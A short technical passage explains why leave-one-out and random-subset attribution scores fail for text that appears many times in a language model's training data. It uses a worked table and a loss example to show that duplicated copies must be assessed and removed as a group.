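Even exact leave-one-out retraining can give a score of zero to every copy of a memorised text, so a better approximation of it would not help. Suppose a model recites a passage, such as the MIT licence, if its training data contains at least one copy. If there are two copies, removing either one leaves the other, so each correctly scores zero, although together they are the only cause of the recitation.

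The random-subset method gives different scores because a subset that leaves out one copy may also leave out the others. If there are k copies and each subset contains a fraction q of the documents, each copy's score is (1 − q)^(k − 1), the chance that all the other copies are missing.

| Copies in the training data | Leave-one-out | Subsets of 70% | Subsets of 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
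| 2 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.008 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.00002 | 0.08 |

Feldman and Zhang used subsets containing 70% of the training data, while Zhang and colleagues used subsets containing 25%. Their scores for duplicated examples are therefore not comparable, even though both groups used the same estimator.

Adding up the scores of the copies doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose the loss on a passage starts at 4 and each copy reduces it by 10%. After 40 copies, the loss is 0.06. Removing one copy raises it by 0.0066, so the 40 individual effects add up to 0.26. Removing all 40 copies raises it by 3.94. Even perfect leave-one-out scores would add up to only about 7% of the copies' combined effect.

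Extraction tends to select repeated text, so this situation is common among memorised sequences. Removing one copy of the paragraph that occurs 40,382 times in GPT-Neo's training data would have almost no effect. The researcher has to find all the copies, including those with small changes in wording, and remove them as a group. Text search works well for finding them, but only retraining without the whole group would show whether the model could still have learned the passage from the remaining data.
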